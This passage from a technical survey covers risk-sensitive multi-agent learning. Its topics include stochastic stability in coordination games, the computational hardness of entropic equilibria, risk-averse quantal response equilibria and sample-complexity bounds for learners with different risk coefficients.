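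The log 2 comes from the need for a majority. If half the population plays i, an agent that plays i has an even chance of meeting another agent that does. For positive β, that chance alone makes the entropic risk of playing i at least the full payoff minus (log 2)/β. If (log 2)/β is smaller than δ, action i beats every alternative even when slightly less than half the population plays it. Leaving the equilibrium then takes mistakes by more than half the agents, while reaching it from any other state takes mistakes by fewer than half.

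The risk-averse half of the theorem is similar. Suppose the worst payoff of action i exceeds the best payoff any other action can get against i, by δ. Then the state in which everyone plays i is uniquely stable in large populations if β is below −(log 2)/δ.

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate both halves of the theorem with a four-action game. The second action pays 10 against itself but −10 against two of the others, and no other action pays more than 7. With this margin of 3, the theorem guarantees the second action for β above 0.231. The fourth action never pays less than 2, while every other action pays 0 against it. With this margin of 2, the theorem guarantees the fourth action for β below −0.347. They also computed the exact long-run distribution for 20 agents with a mistake rate of about 3.6 per cent, and found that it puts more weight on the second action as β rises.

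These bounds are sufficient but can be far from the true boundary. In the stag hunt, the theorem guarantees stag only for β above 0.693 and hare only for β below −0.347, although the two-action result puts the boundary at 0.281.

### Waiting times

Large populations and vanishing noise make the stable state unambiguous, but they also make agents very slow to reach it. Suppose risk-neutral agents all start by hunting stag and err in 1 per cent of revisions. Ten agents need about 1.3 million revisions on average to reach the threshold at which hare becomes as good as stag, and a hundred agents need about 3 × 10⁵². As β approaches its critical value, the population size at which the theorem begins to hold may also grow without limit.

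Over any realistic period, a large population with rare mistakes stays at the equilibrium that its starting point leads to. β affects which equilibrium that is by moving the threshold. Best replies lead to all-stag from 11 per cent of the possible starting shares at β = −1, 40 per cent at β = 0 and 71 per cent at β = 1. The effect is in the same direction as in the theorem, but it is gradual, with no switch at a critical value.

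### Mistakes that depend on the situation

The mutation model assumes that agents err equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question this assumption using the same stag hunt with all payoffs doubled. Agents who all hunt stag already earn the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to experiment, while agents who all hunt hare might try stag in the hope of earning more.

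If the mistake rate is ε when hare is the better reply and ε to the power a when stag is, each mistake on the way out of all-stag counts a times as much. For risk-neutral agents in a large population, stag then becomes the stable choice once 0.4a exceeds 0.6, which means a must exceed 1.5. At β = −1, a must exceed about 8.1. Strong risk aversion therefore makes the safe equilibrium harder, but not impossible, to displace.

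Bergin and Lipman prove that this is a general problem. By choosing suitable small mistake rates for each state, one can approximate any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes arbitrarily closely. Differences between the rates matter only if the rates vanish at different speeds, so keeping mistakes ten times as common in one state as in another changes nothing in the limit.

Boncinelli and Bilancini give another example, in which agents err less often when their realised payoffs are high. A maximin equilibrium can then emerge even if it isn't risk-dominant. A critical β therefore depends on both the game and the noise model, so anyone using β to steer a population would need to know how its members err.

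### Agents who do not share a β

In a single population, the theorems assume that everyone has the same β, but some variation doesn't change the result. If every agent's threshold is above one half, everyone prefers hare whenever at most half the population hunts stag, so all-hare is still the harder equilibrium to leave when mistakes are uniform. Newton (2021), in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules*, develops the general point that behavioural rules which each have the asymmetry behind the classic results can be combined without losing it.

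The result changes when some agents' thresholds are below one half and others' are above it. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies a population with two risk attitudes. In its example, action A has a payoff of 4 against A and 0 against B, while action B has a payoff of 3 against A and 2 against B. Thirty per cent of the agents have β = 2 and play A if more than 2 per cent of the population does. The rest have β = −0.5 and play A only if more than 88 per cent does. If the first group plays A and the second plays B, no agent gains by switching.

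With 100 agents, this polarised state is also the stochastically stable one. Reaching it takes 3 mistakes if everyone starts by playing B and 13 if everyone starts by playing A, while leaving it takes at least 28. The average payoff is 1.97, compared with 4 if everyone played A and 2 if everyone played B, so the mixture of risk attitudes does slightly worse than universal caution. If everyone played A, every agent would be better off both on average and by its own entropic valuation.

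A designer who controls some of the agents could try to fix this by raising their β. In the follow-up, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this works if the designer raises β by enough in enough agents, and that a larger increase cannot make up for changing too few agents, nor more agents for too small an increase. In the example, the share of risk-seeking agents would have to rise from 30 to about 76 per cent, however high their β. This is because the remaining cautious agents abandon A as soon as about 12 per cent of the population plays B, even if the others become more risk-seeking.

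### No environment and nothing to estimate

The only state in these models is the number of agents playing each action. In a Markov game, the payoff matrix at each state would change as the agents revised their policies, so there would be no fixed matrix from which to calculate a threshold.

The agents in the model also know their payoffs and the exact share of the population playing each action. Mohammadi and colleagues present their theorems as a formal counterpart to simulations in which risk-seeking learners coordinate on the better equilibrium. Learners that estimate action values from their own experience face an extra difficulty, because a hunter who has rarely tried stag with a willing partner may never find out that the payoff is 4.

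## Proofs about how hard equilibria are to compute

Agents that know every payoff and transition probability may still be unable to find an equilibrium, because the calculation can take too long. Theorists measure this difficulty by how fast the time or memory needed grows with the size of the game. A calculation counts as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

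### Why Nash equilibria are hard to find

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but Nash's proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which gives no fast way to find one. Computer scientists put search problems of this kind in a class called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, we are given the start of a path through a network too large to write out, and we have to find the end of some path. Following the path always works but can take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is at least as hard as every other problem in PPAD, even if a close approximation will do. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in the class, which most researchers believe is impossible.

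Equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are much easier to compute, and so are coarse correlated equilibria of one-shot games. Agents can reach the latter by no-regret learning, in which each agent adjusts its play until, on average, no fixed strategy would have done better in hindsight. Mazumdar and colleagues object that a game can have a great many coarse correlated equilibria, that agents need some way to coordinate, and that some of these equilibria use strictly dominated actions. In discounted games without a last step, even coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute if the policies must be stationary.

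For every nonzero β, finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard in some games as in the hardest risk-neutral ones. Suppose a game has positive payoffs v, and agents with a positive β instead receive rewards r = (1/β) log v. Then exp(βr) = v, so under Fei and Xu's objective the new game has the same Nash equilibria as the original has for risk-neutral agents. For negative β, the same construction works if the original payoffs are first shifted below 0 and log v is replaced by log(−v).

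### Two opposed players who take turns

In a turn-based game, only one player chooses at a time, so nobody has to randomise to stay unpredictable. Baier and colleagues prove that their zero-sum games, in which the maximising player is risk-averse, are determined, meaning the value is the same whichever player commits to a strategy first. Both players also have optimal strategies that use neither memory nor randomness.

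The proof turns rewards into survival probabilities. For negative β, exp(βr) lies between 0 and 1, and the exponential of a total reward R is the product of the exponentials of its parts. So exp(βR) equals the probability of surviving an episode in which collecting a reward r ends play with probability 1 − exp(βr). The maximising player wants this probability to be low, while the opponent tries to survive until reaching a state where no further reward is available. This is a game about reaching a target, and theorists already knew that simple strategies are optimal in such games.

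At β = −log 2 ≈ −0.69, for instance, each unit of reward halves the chance of survival. In the earlier choice between a sure 6 and a gamble on 2 or infinity, the chance of survival is 1/64 with the sure 6 and 1/8 with the gamble. The maximising player takes the sure 6 because it gives the lower chance of survival.

The main computational question is whether the maximising player can guarantee an entropic risk of at least some threshold t. The answer depends on how β and the other numbers are given:

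| Inputs | Two opposed players | One player |
|---|---|---|
| β rational, such as −1 | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | the same |
| β such as −log 2, so that exponentials are powers of a rational number | polynomial memory (PSPACE) | the same |
| The same, with small whole-number rewards and a small coefficient | in NP and coNP | polynomial time |

A problem is in both NP and coNP if every "yes" answer and every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is an optimal strategy for one of the players. Schanuel's conjecture, from number theory, concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. It matters here because an algorithm may have to decide whether two expressions built from powers of e are exactly equal.

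The difficulty therefore comes more from arithmetic than from strategy. Even a coin flip between total rewards of 0 and 1 has an irrational entropic risk of 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.415, at β = −log 2. Agents that can tolerate a small error do not need exact comparisons. Baier and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the optimal value to any accuracy. When the rewards and the coefficient are small, it needs only polynomial time for one player and polynomial memory for two.

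### Many players with different coefficients

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, allow any number of players, each with its own coefficient. The players move a token around a graph, with chance choosing the next position at some points. Payoffs depend only on where the token ends up, and everyone gets 0 if play never ends. (In the body of the paper, a positive parameter means risk-averse, but the abstract uses the opposite sign.)

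Brice and colleagues prove that if no payoff is negative, the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, whatever the coefficients. The proof uses the earlier exponential transformation of payoffs, in the form that keeps a payoff of 0 at 0, so endless play still has a payoff of 0. It then applies an existing theorem about Nash equilibria in games where players try to reach a target. They conjecture that equilibria also exist when payoffs can be negative.

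An equilibrium might be a bad one, so a designer may want to know whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player's entropic value lies within given bounds. Brice and colleagues show that this problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every game. They take the result from Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak, who proved it for games with ten or more risk-neutral players.

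This result formally covers only β = 0, but the problem is just as hard at other finite values of β. In Ummels and Wojtczak's games, each player either wins and gets a payoff of 1 or loses and gets 0. An agent with any finite β therefore prefers the higher probability of winning, so the equilibria are the same at every finite β.

Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2025), makes the same point in general terms. Entropic equilibria include Nash equilibria as a special case, so the problem is undecidable for them too. It remains undecidable even if players cannot randomise. It becomes decidable if players must use stationary strategies, because an equilibrium is then a finite list of probabilities that satisfies a finite list of equations and inequalities. When the exponentials have a rational base, the thesis shows that this version is exactly as hard as deciding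 whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Such a problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but needs no more than polynomial memory.

The paper with Henzinger and Thejaswini assumed Schanuel's conjecture to handle powers of e with rational coefficients. The thesis avoids this assumption by using a newer algorithm for formulas that contain e, but the resulting time bound is triple-exponential. Baier and colleagues' threshold problem leads to the same kind of formulas when its inputs are rational, so the newer algorithm should make the conjecture unnecessary there too.

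### Extreme optimists and pessimists

Brice and colleagues then let β go to plus or minus infinity. An extreme optimist values a strategy at the best payoff that has any chance of occurring, and an extreme pessimist at the worst. Deciding whether an equilibrium meets given payoff bounds becomes NP-complete, so the problem is decidable and a proposed equilibrium can be checked quickly. If all players are extreme optimists, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

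For each player, an equilibrium needs one possible course of play in which the player's payoff equals their value and they cannot improve on it. Brice and colleagues prove that players need to remember only which of these courses they are still following, or whom they are punishing for a deviation. With n positions and p players, this takes at most 3np − 2n + p + 1 memory states.

One of their examples has two pessimists who pass a token back and forth. Whoever holds it can leave, which ends the game with 1 for the leaver and 2 for the other player. If nobody ever leaves, both get 0. No equilibrium gives both players a value of exactly 1. Each would need some chance of being the one who leaves, so one player's private coin would have to decide who leaves, and that player would do better to ignore the coin and never leave. Such an equilibrium does exist if chance visibly decides who holds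 the token first. The first holder leaves, and the players deter refusals by threatening to pass the token forever.

Equilibria are easier to compute for optimists because an optimist only needs a good outcome to remain possible. The algorithm starts with every move allowed and removes moves that lead to a forbidden payoff or give a player a profitable deviation. When no such moves remain, it checks whether every player's value is high enough.

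We can conclude little from these results about agents with a large but finite β. An extreme optimist is indifferent between a 0.1 per cent and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning 4, while an agent with β = 10 values the better chance about 0.69 more. That difference shrinks in proportion to 1/β, so extreme players can approximate these agents well when β is large, but the undecidability remains at every finite β.

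### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues change the equilibrium concept instead. Their agents are risk-averse and also make mistakes. With x(b) and y(c) again the probabilities of the agent's and its partner's actions in a one-shot game, the agent maximises

(1/β) log Σ_c y(c) exp(β Σ_b x(b) r(b, c)) − εν(x), with β < 0.

The first term is the aggregate version of entropic risk. In the second, ν is a regulariser, a strictly convex function that penalises uneven strategies, and ε sets its strength. The agent therefore chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best, which economists call a quantal response. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a Nash equilibrium between agents with such objectives. An RQE always exists because each objective is concave in the agent's own strategy.

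The choice of regulariser matters for the theorem. Negative entropy, Σ x(b) log x(b), gives the logit choice rule when the agent is risk-neutral. For entropic risk, Mazumdar and colleagues use the log barrier, −Σ log x(b), which becomes infinite if any action's probability goes to 0. Their result is that two agents can find an RQE by no-regret learning, whatever the payoffs, if

ε₁ε₂|β₁||β₂| ≥ 1.

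The proof treats the adversary in each agent's dual form as a player in its own right, which replaces the partner's policy y by another policy p at a cost of (1/|β|) KL(p‖y). This gives a game with four players, and in any Nash equilibrium of that game, the two agents' strategies form an RQE of the original. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let all four players use no-regret learning, which leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Their play may be correlated, so take each player's average strategy and ask whether the four averages form a Nash equilibrium.
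2. An agent's payoff is convex in the other players' strategies, so replacing these by their averages can only lower it. The same is true of an adversary, after adding a term to its payoff that depends only on the partner's strategy and so does not affect what the adversary does. By the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player therefore earns at least as much from the correlated play as from any strategy against the averages.
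3. Add up the four payoffs, giving one weight to the first agent and its adversary and another to the second pair. What an agent gains in reward, its adversary loses, so the rewards cancel, and so do the KL costs. Only regularisers remain. With suitable weights, and if the condition holds, their total is a concave function of the strategies, so the total at the averages is at least as high as in the correlated play.
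4. By step 2, no player earns more at the averages than in the correlated play. By step 3, the weighted total is no lower. Every player must therefore earn exactly the same in both, so no player can gain by deviating from the averages, and they form a Nash equilibrium.

In an ordinary general-sum game, step 3 fails because the sum of the agents' rewards can be any function of their actions. The four-player game avoids this by giving each agent its own adversary. The agents then affect each other only through the KL costs, whose strength is 1/|β|, and the condition requires the regularisers to be stronger than this coupling. Strong risk aversion makes the problem easier because each agent responds less to what its partner actually does.

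The condition does not depend on the payoffs, so it also works in finite-horizon Markov games. An algorithm can work backwards from the last step, solving one four-player game for each state and step, even though it computes each game's payoffs only as it goes. The condition stays the same whichever convex risk measure describes the agents' attitude to random transitions.

No-regret learning reaches only an approximate equilibrium in finite time. Mazumdar and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent in numerical experiments on one-shot games, and the resulting policies varied by about 2 per cent over roughly 20 runs.

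The theorem applies to "all games" only when the agents are risk-averse, since the aggregate objective is no longer concave when β is positive. It also does not cover entropic risk with the entropy regulariser, because the KL penalty curves so sharply as one of the partner's probabilities goes to 0 that no finite amount of entropy can offset it in step 2. Mazumdar and colleagues have a result for the entropy regulariser, but it requires a different risk measure, based on the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. They also prove a similar theorem for the action-dependent version of risk aversion, with a stricter condition.

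With more than two agents, they require each agent's ε to be at least the sum of the others' 1/|β|. For this case they assume that the penalty for distortion is jointly convex in the adversary's policy and the opponents' policies, which is false for entropic risk. If two opponents both play left with certainty, or both play right with certainty, and the adversary doesn't change their play, the penalty is 0. Halfway between these two cases, each opponent independently plays left or right with probability 1/2, but the adversary's policy makes their actions always match. The penalty is then log 2, whereas convexity would require it to be 0. A penalty based only on how far each opponent's own probabilities move would satisfy the assumption, but it would let the adversary coordinate the opponents' actions without penalty.

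### Learning without a last step

Backward calculation needs a last step, which infinite-horizon games don't have. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, look for stationary RQEs of discounted two-player games of this kind. They use the same four-player construction but replace the argument about averages with one about monotonicity. A game is strongly monotone if, roughly, the players' incentives always pull different strategy profiles together at a rate of at least α. Such a game has exactly one equilibrium, and a small change in the payoffs moves it only slightly. As before, the rewards don't matter, so whether the game is monotone depends only on the risk measures and regularisers.

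Applying their criterion to entropic risk with the log barrier shows that the RQE is unique if ε₁|β₂| and ε₂|β₁| are both above 1/4. For two identical agents, the condition becomes ε|β| > 1/4, which is weaker than Mazumdar and colleagues' condition, where the threshold is 1.

Zhang and Mazumdar then define a Bellman operator, a rule for updating Q at every state and joint action. The new Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, where that value is what the agent gets in the RQE of the one-shot game whose payoffs are the current Q. If the operator is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different estimates closer together, repeated updates converge to a single Q, and the corresponding policies are an RQE of the Markov game. Their theorem gives this for discount factors γ up to

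α / (α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)),

where A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions and L limits how fast the cost of distortion can change.

As stated, however, no cost function can meet all the theorem's assumptions. The cost must be a metric, and strong monotonicity requires it to be strongly convex in the adversary's policy. Strong convexity makes the midpoint between two policies less than half as far from each of them as they are from each other. The path through the midpoint is then shorter than the direct one, which violates the triangle inequality. The error looks repairable, because the proof uses the triangle inequality only to limit how much the cost changes with the partner's policy, and one could assume such a limit directly. The KL divergence has no such limit when the partner's probabilities can approach 0. The log barrier keeps them away from 0, so a version of the theorem for entropic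 risk may be possible.

Even the repaired theorem would cover only very impatient agents if the limit L has to hold for all policies. A cost that is zero when the adversary does not change the partner's policy cannot have α above √2 L. The discount factor γ can then be at most 0.2 with two actions per player and at most about 0.1 with ten, whereas reinforcement learning commonly uses values of 0.9 or more. The paper has no experiments, and its update rule applies the full operator each time, which requires the transition probabilities, so it is closer to averaged value iteration than to Q-learning from experience.

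An actor-critic algorithm for RQE followed in 2026. Its actor, which adjusts the policy, learns faster than its critic, which estimates values. This suits the problem because small changes in the estimated values change the equilibrium only slightly. The algorithm converges to a stationary RQE from any starting point, with a bound on the number of samples it needs. In tests across several environments, it converged better than risk-neutral baselines.

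### How far an RQE is from a Nash equilibrium

These results make equilibria easier to compute by changing the agents' objectives. The change would matter little if ε and |β| could both be small, because an RQE would then be close to an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The condition rules this out. Any condition of this kind must do so, since otherwise no-regret learning would quickly find approximate Nash equilibria in every two-player game, and finding them is PPAD-hard.

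Two small games give an idea of the size of the change. One is the prisoner's dilemma from before, and the other is the first version of the stag hunt, in which hare always pays 2. Both players have the same parameters, with a log barrier and ε|β| = 1, the least that Mazumdar and colleagues' condition allows:

| β | ε | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Hunts stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10 | 48.8% | 49.7% |
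| −1 | 1 | 38.2% | 33.0% |
| −10 | 0.1 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| −100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The agents at the top of the table are close to risk-neutral but choose almost at random, while those at the bottom choose accurately but care almost only about the worst case. At β = −1, the agents play a strictly dominated action 38 per cent of the time, although Mazumdar and colleagues criticise coarse correlated equilibria for allowing dominated actions at all. Zhang and Mazumdar's weaker requirement allows an ε just above 0.25 at β = −1, which reduces cooperation to about 19 per cent and stag hunting to about 13 per cent.

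In the stag hunt without a regulariser, both agents hunting stag is an equilibrium at every β. A regulariser strong enough to make the RQE unique removes the coordination problem, but identical agents then hunt stag less than half the time at every β. Such an RQE does not help explain how agents reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

A general bound on how much an agent can gain by deviating from an RQE is also weak. With a log barrier, an agent with A actions can gain at most (A − 1)ε, measured by its entropic risk without the regulariser. Measuring the gain by expected payoff instead adds at most |β|D²/8 to this bound, where D is the range of payoffs. For two identical agents with two actions each, the total bound is at least 0.71D under the condition ε|β| ≥ 1, and at least 0.35D if ε|β| only has to be 1/4. The actual gain can be much smaller. In the stag hunt at β = −1 and ε = 1, where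 the payoff range is 4, a hunter would gain 0.22 on average by always hunting hare.

Rescaling the payoffs does not loosen the condition. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying β by 10 and dividing ε by 10, so ε|β| stays the same. If a designer keeps both parameters fixed while the rewards grow, the agents will therefore move down the table, towards worst-case play.

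Mazumdar and colleagues' condition concerns the product of all four parameters, so one agent's parameters can be more moderate if the other's are more extreme. For example, an agent with β = −0.1 and ε = 0.1 meets it if its partner has β = −10 and ε = 10, but such a partner plays almost at random unless the rewards are large. RQE is easier to defend as a description of behaviour when agents really are noisy and risk-averse, and Mazumdar and colleagues find parameters within their condition that reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games.

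## Proofs about learning from samples when agents differ in risk preference

The results on computing equilibria assume that the agents know the game, but learning agents usually have to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from repeated play. Fei and Xu study how many episodes this takes when each agent has its own β. In their setting, called self-play, one learning program chooses policies for all the agents, has them play K episodes of H steps each, and sees every state, action and reward. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

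### The exponential cost in samples

An agent's shortfall in an episode is how much its entropic value would rise if it switched to a best response while the others kept their policies. The ordinary regret is the sum, over K episodes, of the largest shortfall of any agent in each episode. If regret grows as √K, as it does for good algorithms, the average of these largest shortfalls falls towards 0 as K grows.

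With entropic objectives, the constant in front of √K can be enormous. It contains the factor

Φ(β) = (exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H),

which is the same for β and −β and approaches 1 as β goes to 0. The average shortfall is the regret divided by K, so a regret Φ times as large means that agents need Φ² times as many episodes to reach the same average. For H = 10:

| \|β\| | Φ | Φ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
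| 0.1 | 1.72 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 870 |
| 1 | 2,200 | 4.9 million |

Fei and Xu prove that every algorithm has, on some game, expected ordinary regret of at least order Φ(β\*)√(KH²), where β\* is the coefficient furthest from 0. In the game they construct, only the most risk-sensitive agent's choice matters. This agent picks one of two actions at the first step. Each action leads, with an unknown probability, to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The other agents get a constant reward and have no shortfall.

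The difficulty comes from rare outcomes. If β = 1, H = 10, and an action pays 9 with a probability of exp(−9), or 1 in 8,103, and nothing otherwise, its expected payoff is about 0.001, but its entropic risk is 0.693. If the chance of winning were a quarter higher, the entropic risk would be 0.811. The agent's objective therefore depends on a difference that takes on the order of 130,000 plays to detect. Rare bad outcomes cause the same difficulty for a risk-averse agent. At β = −1, an action that pays nothing with a probability of 1 in 8,103 and 9 otherwise has an entropic risk of only 8.307.

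The theorem is weaker than it looks because it requires log log K to be at least of order |β\*|(H − 1). In the proof, this means that log K must be at least about exp(|β\*|(H − 1)), so for β = 1 and H = 10, K must be at least about 10^3519. For such a K, Φ is smaller than log K, and the theorem's notation omits logarithmic factors. An intermediate step of the proof is more useful. It applies once K exceeds 16 exp(|β\*|(H − 1)), or about 130,000 here, and shows that regret is at least of order exp(|β\*|(H − 1)/2)√K/|β\*|. For β = 1, this is about 90√K at H = 10 and 13,000√K at H = 20. Regret therefore does grow exponentially with |β\*|(H − 1), but the proven exponent is about half the one in Φ.

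### Equilibrium bias

Because the lower bound depends on the most risk-sensitive agent, an algorithm can match it while performing badly for the other agents. Fei and Xu call this equilibrium bias and illustrate it with a game that has one state and two actions, g and b. Action b gives no reward, and action g gives a reward of Φ(β\*)/√K at every step, whatever the other agents do, with K large enough that this reward is at most 1. In the only equilibrium, every agent always plays g.

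Suppose H = 10, K = 100 million, and two agents have β = 1 and β = 0.1. Action g then yields 0.22 per step, or 2.2 per episode. Consider an algorithm that always has the first agent play g and the second play b. The second agent loses 2.2 in every episode, so the ordinary regret is 220 million. This is exactly Φ(1)√(KH²), so the algorithm looks nearly optimal when judged against the lower bound. But a single-agent algorithm could keep the second agent's regret to the order of Φ(0.1)√(KH²), or about 170,000, which is 1,282 times smaller.

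The example works because the reward for g shrinks as K grows. In a fixed game, an agent that played b forever would have regret proportional to K, so its failure would be visible under the ordinary measure. An agent that learns slowly in a fixed game, however, can still be acceptable by that measure. If the agent with β = 0.1 has 1,282 times the necessary regret, it takes about 1.6 million times as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall. Fei and Xu suggest that such a bias could destabilise markets or spoil multiplayer games, but they offer no evidence.

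### Risk-balanced regret

To fix this, they divide each agent's shortfall by that agent's own Φ(β) before taking the largest. The sum over episodes is the risk-balanced regret. In the example, the second agent's loss of 2.2 becomes 1.28 per episode, or 128 million in total. The lower bound for the new measure is of order √(KH²), which is 100,000 here, so the algorithm no longer looks close to optimal.

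Ordinary regret is at most Φ(β\*) times risk-balanced regret, so a bound on risk-balanced regret also gives a bound on ordinary regret. Fei and Xu divide the old lower bound on ordinary regret by Φ(β\*) to get the new one on risk-balanced regret, which therefore has the same condition on K. At more realistic values of K, with β = 1 and H = 10, the intermediate step gives only about 0.04√K, compared with 10√K in the theorem.

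Despite its name, the new measure treats agents unequally in units of reward. Fei and Xu call a policy a (β, ε)-approximate equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε times its own Φ by deviating. With ε = 0.001 and H = 10, an agent with β = 0.1 can gain at most 0.0017, while one with β = 1 may be able to gain as much as 2.2 of a possible 10. The measure scales each agent's allowed gain to how well an agent with its β could learn alone, so it allows larger gains for agents whose β makes learning harder.

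### MARS-VI

Fei and Xu's algorithm, Multi-Agent Risk-Sensitive Value Iteration (MARS-VI), repeats these steps in every episode:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting which states have followed each joint action at each state and step.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it uses these probabilities in the exponential Bellman equation to estimate exp(βQ) for every agent.
3. It turns each estimate into an upper and a lower limit on Q by adding or subtracting a bonus proportional to |exp(βn) − 1|√(S/N). Here n is the number of steps left, S is the number of states, and N counts past visits to that state and joint action at that step.
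4. At each state, it passes the upper limits to an equilibrium solver as signed exponentials, the form of payoff described earlier for best responses. The solver returns a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, which becomes the policy.
5. The agents play the episode, and the algorithm updates its counts.

Using the upper limits encourages exploration, because a joint action that the agents have rarely tried gets a large bonus, and one they have never tried gets the highest possible value. The algorithm outputs the policy with the smallest gap between the upper and lower values at the start of the game.

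To get an upper limit on Q, the algorithm adds the bonus to its estimate of exp(βQ) when β is positive and subtracts it when β is negative, because exp(βQ) then falls as Q rises. Suppose two steps remain, the estimate of Q is 1.10, and the bonus is a tenth of |exp(2β) − 1|. At β = 1, the estimated exponential is 3 and the bonus is 0.64, so the upper limit is log 3.64 = 1.29. At β = −1, the estimated exponential is 0.333 and the bonus is 0.086, so the upper limit is −log 0.247 = 1.40. Adding the bonus in this second case would give the lower limit, 0.87, so the agent would avoid what it knew least about.

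With high probability, the risk-balanced regret of MARS-VI is at most of order √(KH⁴S²A), ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the number of joint actions. The bound holds for all three kinds of equilibrium and does not depend on the agents' coefficients. It exceeds the lower bound by a factor of HS√A. As every β goes to 0, it becomes a known bound for risk-neutral agents.

Fei and Xu cover risk-seeking and risk-averse agents in one proof by tracking the gap between each agent's upper and lower limits on a common scale. For positive β, an error in exp(βV) compounds backwards through the episode, as it does for a single learner. For negative β, the error doesn't grow, because exp(βr) is at most 1. But exp(βV) is then almost flat where V is high, so converting the error back into units of reward can multiply it by as much as exp(|β|H). The exponential factor enters the calculation at a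 different point for each kind of agent, but Φ is the same for both.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Normalising the regret removes Φ from the bound, but the number of episodes needed to limit how much an agent can gain still depends on Φ. MARS-VI finds a (β, ε)-approximate equilibrium in about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. In a game with ten steps, ten states and two agents with two actions each, suppose no agent should be able to gain more than 0.1. If the agents have |β| = 0.1, ε can be 0.058, and the formula gives about 1.2 billion episodes. If one agent has |β| = 1, ε must be 0.000045, and the formula gives about 1.9 quadrillion. These figures are worst-case guarantees that omit constants and logarithms, and an actual run might need far fewer episodes, but the ratio between them equals the ratio of Φ² at the two values of |β|.

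The number of joint actions, A, is the product of the numbers of actions available to each agent. Ten agents have 1,024 joint actions if each has two actions, and about 60 million if each has six. The bound on the number of episodes grows in proportion to A, and therefore exponentially with the number of agents. For risk-neutral agents, some algorithms avoid this exponential growth.

Computing the equilibria can also be an obstacle. Linear programming finds correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in time polynomial in A, but finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and MARS-VI would need one for every state and step in every episode. The guarantee covers only the number of episodes, not this computing time.

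Fei and Xu ran no experiments. Their theorem shows that agents with different risk coefficients can learn some equilibrium of an unknown game, but not which one they will learn. In a stag hunt, for example, the guarantee for MARS-VI would hold whether the solver returned the equilibrium where both agents hunt stag or the one where both hunt hare.

### RQE in large state spaces

MARS-VI keeps a separate count for every state and joint action, which is impossible when the state space is continuous or very large. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz, Mazumdar and Ratliff replace the table with a linear approximation. They also replace the Nash solver with one that computes an RQE, the equilibrium of risk-averse agents who sometimes choose worse actions.

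A list of d numbers, called features, describes each state and joint action. The stag hunt on a grid has 200 features, built from the agents' positions, what they carry, their distances to the nearest stag and hare, and their actions. Gonzales and colleagues assume that rewards, transition probabilities and each agent's Q in the equilibrium are linear in the features. An agent then needs to learn only d weights for each step. The assumption is strong, and features chosen by hand may not satisfy it.

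Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, again works backwards before each episode:

1. It computes an approximate RQE at the next state from the current estimates of Q.
2. It values that equilibrium for each agent by applying one risk measure to the partner's actions and another to the random transition.
3. It fits the weights by regression, so that the features predict the reward plus this value as well as possible.
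4. It adds a bonus for combinations of features that are rare in the data, and caps the result.

The agents then play the RQE of the resulting estimates.

Gonzales and colleagues argue that an RQE is also more stable than a Nash equilibrium when the estimates contain errors. In their example, two agents get 1 each if both choose the first action, α each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. A solver that always picks the better equilibrium switches from the first action to the second as α passes 1, so a tiny error in an estimated payoff can reverse the policy. The action probabilities in an RQE should shift by no more than a constant times the error.

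This stability depends on the RQE being unique, which the paper treats as automatic. The regulariser makes each agent's best response unique, but a game can still have several equilibria. For example, in the one-shot stag hunt where hunting hare always gives a reward of 2, two agents with β = −1 and an entropy regulariser of strength ε = 0.1 have one RQE in which both almost always hunt stag and another in which both almost always hunt hare. The regulariser has to be strong enough, as in the conditions for computing an RQE, to guarantee that a solver won't jump between equilibria.

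### The price of robustness

Gonzales and colleagues measure regret by how much an agent could gain under its own modified objective, which includes its risk aversion and the regulariser. The regret is 0 if the agents play an exact RQE in every episode, even if someone could still gain expected reward by deviating. With entropic risk towards the environment, their bound is of order

B√(Kd³H³) + KH(e₁ + e₂ + e₃).

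B is the cap on values. The errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ come from estimating the risk of transitions, estimating the risk of the partner's actions, and solving for the equilibrium. The number of states does not appear in the bound. The second term grows in proportion to K, so the average regret levels off at H times the sum of the errors unless the algorithm reduces those errors.

The regulariser raises the first term. For entropy regularisation, the cap is B = H(1 + ε log A′), where ε is the regulariser's strength (as in the earlier notation for RQE) and A′ is the number of actions of one agent. With six actions and ε = 1, B is 2.8 times H. A March 2026 preprint of the paper describes this increase as the trade-off for uniqueness and stability.

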